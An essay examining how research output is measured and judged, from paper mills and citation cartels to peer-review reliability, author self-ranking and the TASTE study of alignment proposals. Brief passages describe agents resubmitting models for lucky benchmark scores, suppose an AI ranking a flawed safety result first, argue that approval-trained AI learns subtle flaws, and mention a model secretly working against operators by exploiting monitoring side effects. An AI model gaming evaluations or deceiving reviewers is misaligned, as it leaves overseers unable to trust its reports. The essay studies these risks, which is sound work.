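A paper mill is a business that mass-produces poor or fabricated papers and sells them to people who need publications. For *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) assembled 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from mills. The number of such papers had been doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature had been doubling every 15 years. If both rates held for six years, suspected mill output would grow 16-fold and the whole literature would grow by about a third.

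Richardson and colleagues warn that better detection could produce part of this trend, although they also think that most mill papers escape notice.

Paper mills need editors as well as authors. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors who accepted unusually many papers that were later retracted or publicly criticized, or who often had their own papers handled by such editors. These 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers, but they handled 30.2% of the papers it later retracted. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted.

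The usual penalties work slowly. Richardson and colleagues traced 2,213 papers that shared duplicated images, and journals had retracted only about a third of them. Citation databases can also drop a journal, and its papers then no longer count in many evaluations. One business, ARDA, advertised guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals. After the database Scopus dropped a group of them, ARDA replaced them on its website with others. These journals often published papers far outside their stated subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV care.

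Universities gain from inflated counts too. *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices* (2024) examined 16 universities whose combined output rose by 266% between 2019 and 2023, while a comparison group's rose by 10%. Their median world rank by number of publications improved from below 2,000th to 575th.

Citations can be traded in the same way. In a citation cartel, authors or journals agree to cite one another, which raises each member's count even if no one outside the cartel has found the work useful. *Analysis of publications by authors of Ukrainian institutes in Scopus-delisted titles* (2022) notes that Ukraine's national evaluation did not limit the effect of self-citation or penalise cartels. The evaluation also counted citations from journals that Scopus had dropped. The scale of such trading is hard to estimate because a traded citation looks the same as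 an honest one. Cartels can be detected mainly from the pattern of who cites whom, which can't be seen in a citation total.

### What language models changed

Language models have made honest researchers more productive as well as helping dishonest ones. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI-assisted abstracts, they measured how the wording of abstracts written before ChatGPT changed when a language model rewrote them. They then compared each author's output before and after their first AI-assisted abstract with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

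Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on the preprint server arXiv, 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% on the social science server SSRN. The gains were larger for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% in biology. Some of the extra papers may therefore report sound research that the difficulty of writing in English had held up.

The study could not establish cause. Authors chose when to adopt AI, and a productive spell may have made a first detection more likely. The models also dated from 2024 or earlier and could help with writing but could not run a research project as today's agents can.

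Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex prose still indicated good research. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and merit by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

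Careless authorship may explain some of the reversal. The detector misses papers whose authors thoroughly edit the model's text, so the papers it flags probably include a disproportionate share by authors who don't. Either way, a reviewer has little reason to treat impressive prose in an AI-written paper as a good sign.

The change in style extends to prestigious journals. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, across disciplines and journal tiers. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will turn to authors' reputations and institutions, which would disadvantage the newcomers whom AI has helped to write.

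AI conferences were growing quickly even before agents could write papers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions rose from 1,676 in 2017 to 12,107 in 2025 at ICML, and from 3,240 to 21,575 at NeurIPS. More papers also produce more citations. Su and colleagues followed a set of ICML submissions and found that they gained citations fastest around the deadlines of major conferences, especially the largest ones. The same number of citations therefore means less in a year when more papers are written.

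*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years. The Chinese journalist 闻乐 (2026) adds that arXiv complained of "thin" papers with little content and "salami" papers, which slice one study into several.

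In autumn 2025, arXiv began requiring peer review before it would post review articles and position papers. Since October 1, 2026, it has also limited everyone to two submissions a month, counting any that its moderators reject. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the limit has sharpened a wider argument about how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, even if researchers with AI tools can answer a question in days.

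The limit of two submissions a month protects the moderators. One person would need almost seven years to post the 163 methods from Chen and colleagues' run on deception. But the limit restricts solid studies as well as filler, and a laboratory can get around it by adding submitters. The main benefit for a reviewer may be that each author has to choose which work to submit.

### Fifty filler papers for the price of one study

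Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 1,000 units. A solid study takes 100 units and a filler paper takes 2, so the laboratory can produce either ten solid studies or 500 filler papers. A funder who counts papers will rate the 500 filler papers fifty times as highly as the ten solid studies.

Filler can displace solid research even if no one changes their behaviour. Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 units of funding, and one spends it on 10 solid studies while the other spends it on 500 filler papers. If the funder divides the next year's 2,000 units in proportion to papers published, the first laboratory receives about 39 units, less than the 100 it needs for a single study.

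Peer review helps less than one might expect. If journals accept 80% of solid studies and 10% of filler, the first laboratory publishes eight papers and the second publishes 50. The second laboratory publishes fewer papers than the first only if the acceptance rate for filler is below one-fiftieth of the rate for solid work, or 1.6% in this case. Authors can also resubmit rejected papers. A filler paper with an independent 10% chance at each journal has a 65% chance of being accepted by at least one of ten. Counting rejected submissions towards a quota, as arXiv does, is a sensible response.

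The problem remains even if AI also makes good research easier to produce. If the effort needed for a solid study falls from 100 units to 50, while the effort for a filler paper falls from 2 units to 0.2, the effort that goes into one solid study could produce 250 filler papers, up from 50.

### Repairing the counts

Three common fixes for raw counts are to compare papers within their own field, ignore self-citations, and judge researchers on a few of their best works. Each corrects a real fault, but all three would face a harder test from a laboratory whose agents have written 500 filler papers and can cite one another at will.

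A field-normalised percentile ranks a paper's citations against those of papers from the same field and year. This is fairer to mathematicians, who cite less than biologists, and it adjusts for years in which everyone receives more citations. But the laboratory can still raise its papers' percentiles by lengthening their reference lists. In Su and colleagues' sample of 1,527 ICML submissions, a quarter received at least 11 citations over 16 months. If each of the 500 filler papers cites 11 of the others, they would average 11 citations each, the threshold for that top quarter. Only 22 papers in the sample received more than 150 citations, and the agents could get any paper more than 150 by citing it in a third of their output.

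Filler papers distort citation percentiles even when nobody cites them. A paper that ranks 200th of 1,000 in its field by citations is in the top 20%. If the field gains 1,000 uncited papers, the same paper is in the top 10%.

Ignoring self-citations would remove the laboratory's advantage if all its papers carried the same author's name, but not if its agents published under different names or if two laboratories cited each other. An evaluator could instead ignore all citations between papers from the same operator, but would need to know who ran each agent. That rule would also discard some valid evidence, since one agent may cite another because it built on that agent's method.

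Judging a laboratory by a few of its best papers is the most robust of the three methods, as long as someone reads them. If each laboratory submits five papers, its other 495 don't count, and the evaluator's workload no longer depends on how much the laboratory writes. If the evaluator looks up the five papers' citations instead of reading them, the agents can direct all their citations to those five.

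Even with honest scores, producing more papers gives a laboratory some advantage. Suppose all papers are equally good and their scores differ only by random error. The highest-scoring of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest-scoring of 500 about three. An evaluator should therefore ask how many papers the laboratory chose from and judge the chosen ones without using the scores that got them selected. The chosen papers also don't show how often the laboratory's ordinary papers are wrong, which anyone planning to build on one of those needs to know.

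### What counts still measure

Counts remain useful for measuring activity. arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September and the almost 9,000 support tickets that came with them are a good guide to how many moderators it needs. The number of methods an automated laboratory has tried shows how much to discount its best score.

Counts also measure coverage. Counting distinct techniques instead of methods showed how little Chen and colleagues' agents had explored on sycophancy. A funder who counts papers by topic can find alignment failures that nobody is studying. A high count is weaker evidence that a failure is being studied, since even a hundred papers on it may all be filler.

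Unusual counts can also help investigators decide where to look. Richardson and colleagues found the suspicious editors at *PLOS ONE* by comparing each editor's number of retracted papers with the number expected by chance. This gave them a list of people to investigate, but someone still had to examine the papers to establish what had gone wrong.

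## What peer review scores and authors' own rankings predict

Paper and citation counts are easy to inflate, so most funders, journals and conferences also ask researchers from the same field to score papers or grant proposals, and use the scores to decide what to accept. These peer review scores are available within weeks or months, long before citations become informative.

A score is reliable if a second group of reviewers would give roughly the same one. Scores that vary at random from one group to the next can't have much predictive validity, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting their references. The committees would always agree without choosing the best work.

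### How often reviewers agree

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the NeurIPS 2014 programme and sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found almost the same level of agreement.

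| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If two committees each accept a share p of papers at random, they will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the papers. In 2021 p was 22.7%, which gives 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but their rate was still closer to 35.1% than to zero. Some of the disputed papers were borderline, and disagreement fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases that a committee had marked as a close call.

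The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One set of committees picked 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In a search for the best 3% of a large pile of AI-written papers, much of the shortlist would probably depend on who reviewed them. Unanimity within a committee is little protection against this, since 24 papers received unanimous but opposite decisions from their two committees. Reviewers also differed over which papers raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common.

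Part of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as

score = f + b + ε,

where f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is the reviewer's general generosity, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Once they had removed b, the other two terms had almost equal variances (1.28 for f and 1.27 for ε). About half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

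Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel much of ε. If reviewers formed their opinions independently, these variances would give a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two three-person committees, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and converge, so some of their agreement is specific to that committee. If so, averaging three reviewers who confer removes less of ε than averaging three who work separately.

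Grant panels are unreliable too. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied 2,705 Australian medical proposals, each scored by a panel of 7 to 13 people. They simulated slightly different panels by drawing scores at random from the real ones, so that some members counted twice and others not at all. Of the 620 proposals that had won funding, 59% lost it in at least some simulations. Only 9% of all proposals won every time, 29% won sometimes and 61% never won.

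The 59% includes every funded proposal that lost in at least one simulation, so it isn't the share of winners that a single rerun would replace. The method may also understate how much funding decisions vary, because all the simulated scores came from people who had sat through the same discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more. Their results suggest that panels are more consistent about rejections, since 80% of the unfunded proposals were not funded in any simulation.

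### What grant scores predict

Researchers test whether reviewers choose well by comparing review scores with later outcomes. Almost all measure those outcomes by citations, which are weak evidence that a finding is correct.

*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) covers 6,873 grants that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1980 and 2011. It tests how well reviewers' percentile rankings separated grants that led to a highly cited paper from those that did not. A paper counted as highly cited if its citations put it in the top 10% for its topic, type and year.

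The area under the curve was 0.52. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grant that produced a highly cited paper had a better ranking than a randomly chosen grant that didn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Better-ranked grants did produce a somewhat larger number of highly cited papers, but they also had bigger budgets, and they had no advantage in the number of such papers per million dollars.

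Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found similar results across the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the heart institute's parent agency. They tested whether reviewers' rankings of 102,740 grants, all in the top 20% of proposals, identified those with above-median citations. The area under the curve was 0.54, and the rankings accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the grants with the best possible ranking, 17% produced no citations.

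Even so, following the rankings can help a funder who chooses hundreds of projects. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point of worse ranking was associated with about 9.6 fewer citations. A grant ranked ten points worse therefore had about 96 fewer on average, when the median grant had about 128. But someone using the rankings to choose between two good proposals would do little better than chance.

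Some researchers have found that review scores predict impact more strongly. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied an American biomedical programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications. They grouped grants with identical scores, and the score explained 44% of the variation in the groups' average citations. Averaging removes much of the luck that affects single grants, so the score would explain far less than 44% of the variation between individual grants.

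The relationship in that programme still looks real. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) analysed the same 227 grants in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* and found that those with the best average scores received about twice the normal number of citations for their field and year. A third of the 227 grants received no citations. The programme assembled new panels to suit each year's applications and treated every application as new, whereas the NIH used standing panels and encouraged resubmission. Gallo and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain why the programme's scores predicted more than the NIH's.

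### Why looking only at the winners misleads

All these grant studies include only projects that won funding. Reviewers may have been very good at spotting hopeless proposals, but the studies can't measure this because projects that never took place have no citations to count. This problem, called range restriction, can make a useful score look worthless.

In an imaginary example of the effect, reviewers score ten proposals from 1 to 10, and each proposal later turns out to have the value in the second row.

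| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later value | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten proposals, the correlation between score and value is 0.90. If a funder supports only the four with the highest scores, anyone checking the results later will see scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10 with values of 8, 10, 7 and 9. The correlation among those four is zero, even though the scores identified the four best proposals.

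Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give the example of a test for trainee pilots whose scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training. Among the 13% of applicants with the highest scores, the correlation fell to 0.18.

The range of scores among funded NIH applications is also narrow, since 97% of those that Lindner and Nakamura examined were in the top 30%. Officials had picked out the few winners with poor scores as exceptions, so these weren't typical of poorly scored applications. Officials also negotiated changes before funding, so the funded project was often different from the one that reviewers had scored. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that studies of funded grants can't validate peer review at the NIH.

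Barnett and colleagues disagree, arguing that if reviewers can recognise promising work, better scores should still go with more citations among the winners. Range restriction also seems to explain only part of the weak correlation. If scores and outcomes both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.26 among the top fifth. The same calculation in reverse turns the correlation of about 0.09 in the data from Fang and colleagues into roughly 0.19 among all applicants. Citations don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that scores would predict citations only weakly even among all applicants.

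The relevant correlation depends on the decision. A funder separating sound studies from filler needs to know how well scores perform over the full range, but for a developer choosing among five sound methods, what matters is their performance near the top, where the evidence is discouraging.

### Following the rejected papers

Conferences offer a way around the problem because researchers can publish rejected papers elsewhere. Seven years after their experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers presented at NeurIPS 2014 and of 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. The correlation between review score and citations was 0.05 among the accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

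Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Range restriction may account for some of the difference, since accepted papers have a narrower range of scores.

The NeurIPS reviewers also answered a question about whether each paper might have a major impact. Their answers correlated at 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers, better than the main score did. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use. Reviewer confidence is probably a less useful signal for AI-written papers.

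*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares review scores at the ICLR conference with disruptiveness, which is roughly how much a paper redirects later research instead of extending earlier work. Average review scores had essentially no correlation with disruptiveness. The 8,586 accepted papers and 13,716 rejected papers had almost the same average disruptiveness, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were among the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. Disruptiveness is calculated from citations, so the comparison doesn't show whether reviewers can recognise correct results.

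### One enthusiast against the panel

If panels often miss good work, a funder might let a single enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others with a vote known as a golden ticket. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters argue that averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes over unusual ones that one expert has good reason to back.

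Studies of funded grants are poorly suited to testing this argument. Barnett and colleagues found no link between reviewers' disagreement and later citations, but they point out that their data include only funded proposals, and a proposal with one admirer and several critics would rarely have won funding.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used rejected papers instead. ICLR publishes every reviewer's score for public submissions, including those it turns down. Wang took 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020, and asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had more room. Each rule ranked the rejections within a year and selected a fixed number from the top:

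- Panel mean: the highest average score.
- Highest score: the highest score from any single reviewer.
- Score variance: the most disagreement, whether the odd reviewer out was favourable or hostile.
- Minority support: the largest gap between the highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

A paper with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 has an average of 5 and one clear supporter. A paper with scores of 6, 6, 5 and 5 has an average of 5.5 and no clear supporter. The second paper ranks higher under the panel-mean rule, while the first ranks higher under the minority-support rule.

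Wang compared the papers chosen by each rule with papers drawn by lottery from all the rejections. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile after two years, relative to that year's submissions. The table shows the results when the number of extra places was 10% of the papers accepted that year.

| Rule | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
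| Highest score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The panel mean beat minority support by 7.75 points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. Minority support did no better than a lottery, and the panel mean beat the lottery by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The highest single score predicted citations almost as well as the panel mean, but this alone does not support the golden ticket, because a paper with one very high score usually has a good average too. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that the average could predict, the remainder did not predict citations. A further test compared pairs of papers with the same average, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the usual bar for acceptance. The difference in citations was close to zero.

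Missing data make the result less certain. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Coverage was at least 96% in each year up to 2021 but between 55% and 61% from 2022 onwards. The panel mean still led when Wang assumed that the missing papers had no citations, average citations or the lowest possible percentile. It led by 11 points in the data up to 2022, where 86% of papers had records. Without any assumptions about the missing papers, the effect of minority support could be anywhere from −31 to +30 points, so those papers could have reversed that result.

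The study is also an indirect test of golden tickets, because no ICLR reviewer had one to use. A reviewer with a single ticket might draw on knowledge that a score doesn't capture. Wang adds that golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs, which an average over hundreds of papers could hide. Still, the results are a good reason for a funder with room for a few more projects to take the next ones on the list, unless a project's lone supporter can explain what the other reviewers missed.

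### Authors ranking their own papers

Authors know things about their work that reviewers don't, such as which result barely held up and which idea they plan to pursue next, but they are also biased. When the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 asked authors how likely their papers were to be accepted, the median answer was about 70%, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, but the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions.

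Asking authors to rank several of their own papers avoids much of this bias. An author can call every paper excellent but can't rank one higher without ranking another lower. In January 2023, just after the submission deadline for the ICML conference, Su and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality. Before any reviews were available, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers.

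Su and colleagues had citation data for 1,527 of these papers, by 797 authors. The table compares the papers that authors ranked first and last among their own with the papers that reviewers scored highest and lowest for each author. The review scores are from after the authors had replied to their reviews.

| Average citations | Top paper | Bottom paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, by author's ranking | 27.36 | 13.82 |
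| Accepted, by review score | 25.58 | 17.64 |
| Rejected, by author's ranking | 12.41 | 6.36 |
| Rejected, by review score | 9.99 | 9.15 |

For accepted papers, the citation gap between authors' first and last choices was statistically significant, while the gap by review score could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Su and colleagues don't report a direct test of one gap against the other, so this doesn't establish that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do for accepted papers. The contrast is sharper among rejected papers, where review scores barely separated an author's most-cited work from the rest.

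A few highly cited papers account for much of the difference in averages. The median accepted paper had eight citations if its author ranked it first and six if its author ranked it last. One paper with 979 citations adds at least 3.5 to the average of 27.36. Its author had ranked it first, but reviewers had scored it below the author's other submissions.

Self-ranking may be most useful for finding highly cited papers. Seventeen of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations had been ranked first by at least one author. Each of the 797 authors had to rank one paper first, so up to 52% of all the papers could have been ranked first, and chance alone could account for as many as 11 or 12 of the 22. Reviewers had given 14 of the 22 the highest score among an author's submissions, only three fewer than authors had ranked first. Five of the 22 had also been ranked last by at least one author.

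Authors might promote their favourites. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing self-citations. On average, authors had also posted their first and last choices online at almost the same time. Among accepted papers with public code, first choices averaged 755 stars on GitHub, compared with 347 for last choices. Stars are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone writing another paper, but they also measure popularity. None of these checks rules out that authors put more work into the projects they believed in and so helped make their own predictions come true.

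Self-rankings are also noisy. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in the NeurIPS 2021 survey, co-authors who ranked the same joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. The rankings may also become less honest once they affect decisions. Su and colleagues announced that ICML would formally use them for the first time in 2026. They cite theoretical work showing that authors do best by ranking truthfully under certain conditions, but an author who badly needs one particular paper accepted may not meet those conditions.

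### Whether an AI could rank its own results

An AAR could rank a hundred of its own results in minutes. Ranking would still limit inflation, since an agent that describes all its results as important would have to place some below others.

But a ranking doesn't measure the papers' overall quality. If an agent produces a hundred filler papers, one of them will still rank first. ICML's authors were ranking papers they had thought worth months of work, whereas an automated laboratory can generate any number of weak results. To learn whether even the top papers were good, someone would need to compare a few papers from different points in the ranking with outside work.

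The agent would also need to know something that the reviewer doesn't. A human author remembers the failed attempts. An agent may know about them while it is working, but a new copy of the same model that sees only the finished papers doesn't know much more than any other reader. Giving the new copy the trace log might restore some of the advantage.

Ranking also doesn't prevent an agent from favouring the wrong result. An agent trained to raise a benchmark score may rank its methods by that score, in which case its first choice adds no information to the scores the reviewer already has. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study that resubmitted models in the hope of a lucky score might have ranked those results first. An AI that wanted people to accept a flawed safety result could also rank it first, because a ranking limits how many results can come first but not which one does.

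The ICML experiment can't settle these questions, because it studied human authors. A similar experiment with AARs would be easy to run. Each agent would rank its methods before seeing the results of a held-out test, and a new copy of the model would rank the same methods from the papers alone. If the agent's ranking predicted the test results better than both the copy's ranking and the benchmark scores, it would provide useful information about the agent's work. Researchers could then tell each agent that its top-ranked method would receive more computing time, and check whether the rankings became less accurate.

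## How well experts and AI models judge alignment proposals

Plans to automate alignment research depend on people being able to grade what AI agents produce. Reviewers in other fields agree with each other only moderately, and their judgments only weakly predict later impact. Alignment researchers disagree about whether they can do better.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Supporters of automation argue that recognising good research takes much less skill than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving it, and a mathematician may need only a week to verify a proof that took a colleague years to find. If alignment research is similar, people can reward an AI for work they could not have done themselves. They can ask the AI for further experiments, or have a second AI look for faults. Their grading need not be perfect, since even a slight preference for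 better work adds up over thousands of examples.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers, expect that if AI is used to do alignment research, it will produce flawed work and reviewers will miss the flaws. Developers want AI's help because they don't know how to make powerful AI safe, so they would be judging answers to a question they can't answer themselves. An AI trained on their approval would learn to produce what they find convincing, whether or not it is correct.

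In a hypothetical set of 100 AI-written proposals, 20 are sound, 40 have an obvious flaw and 40 have a subtle one. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound proposals, 10% of the obviously flawed ones and 80% of the subtly flawed ones. They approve 54, of which 18, or a third, are sound. If training on these approvals teaches the AI to make subtle mistakes in place of obvious ones, the next 100 will contain 20 sound proposals and 80 subtly flawed ones. Reviewers will approve 82 of them, but only 18 of those, or 22%, will be sound.

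The critics can also point to a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about how abruptly AI would become far more capable. Both made reasonable points, and many informed readers could not tell who was right. Reviewers would have the same difficulty with an AI that argued as well as either of them.

One reply is that reviewers don't need to know the right answer. They could reward an AI for good habits of inquiry, such as testing its claims and changing its mind when the evidence goes against it. Developers could check whether this works by training an AI without alignment research published after 2020 and seeing how much of that research it rediscovers. Critics answer that the AI would learn to look careful, and that telling real care from imitation also takes expertise. Having a second AI check the work may not solve the problem, because a long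 argument can contain an error that neither the second AI nor the reader can locate.

The dispute matters little for tasks with clear success criteria, which is partly why Anthropic had its automated researchers work on alignment failures that have public benchmarks. For fuzzier work, much depends on how reliably competent people can judge it, and researchers can measure that reliability.

### How TASTE collected its judgements

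*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether experienced researchers agree about which alignment proposals are better and whether AI models can predict their choices.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the safety organisation Redwood Research had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what question might have led to each proposal. Baig and colleagues then added questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a series of AI graders cut these to three per question, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The final set had 135 proposals of about 250 words each.

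One question was how to anticipate attacks by a model that secretly works against its operators. The proposal was to test whether such a model can learn anything useful from the side effects of monitoring, such as delays. The test would compare attacks by a model that had only read a description of the monitoring with attacks by one that had also seen records of its own earlier sessions.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). For each question they also reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them,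 a total of about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, so a mistake that two partners had talked each other into didn't count as agreement. The table shows how often the preferences matched, with the number compared in brackets. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
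|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Researchers working alone agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and only the strongly confident judgements made after discussion were clearly better than guessing.

The rise from 59% to 68% among strongly confident judgements could be luck, given the number of comparisons. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 judgements after discussion and agreed with the other pair on 62% of them, compared with 59% for all the judgements that researcher had made alone. But averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so if the improvement is real, it came from more than pooling two opinions. Discussion may help people notice which of their firm opinions are based on a mistake.

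Among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when the researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart, though only 18 comparisons met this condition. Baig and colleagues obtained a larger sample by comparing proposals written for different questions. In that sample, agreement among strongly confident judgements with a two-point gap was 59% before discussion (270 pairs) and 79% after it (135 pairs). This is the best evidence in the study that discussion helps, although many of the pairs reuse the same proposals. When confidence was weak or medium, agreement stayed near chance even with a large score gap.

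### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
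| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements arise because reviewers misread a proposal, find its text confusing or don't know the earlier work, and a short conversation can often clear these up. Disagreements about how much each criterion matters are harder to resolve. For example, two researchers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces. One favoured this simple check as a foundational first step, while the other found it unoriginal. Both understood the proposal, and neither changed their ranking after the discussion. A funder could avoid some of these disputes by telling reviewers in advance how much novelty matters.

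Different expectations about the facts are the largest category of disagreement, and discussion can reveal them but not resolve them. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, someone has to try it to find out.

### Choosing pairs with a clear winner

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals where it was fairly clear which one was better. They kept pairs that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs involving 50 proposals. In 74 of these pairs, the proposals answered different questions.

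Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated expert accuracy by drawing one score for each proposal. Each score came from a researcher who had not discussed that proposal with the person whose preference set the answer. In the 85 pairs without tied scores, the preferred proposal had the higher score 77% of the time. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

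The estimate ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs were randomly chosen to stay within the limit. Four proposals still appeared ten times each. Excluding them left 52 pairs, on which expert accuracy was about 70%. The answers also depend heavily on a few people, since one researcher's preferences determined 38 of the 92.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 AI models the researchers' scoring instructions and pairs of proposals, and had each model estimate the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first proposal in a pair. They averaged the estimates over both orders of presentation, with and without the original questions. Fable 5 predicted 60% of the preferences correctly, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was lowest at 41%.

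With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The average across the models was 52%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would probably still have scored close to 60%, so the ranking is mostly noise. The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, and later models may do better.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both versions of the test.

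Small changes in the instructions could matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a researcher's preference but 62% when asked for its own. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier judgements raised Kimi K3's score to 66% and lowered Opus 5's to 41%. Models given these examples often explained their choices using crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

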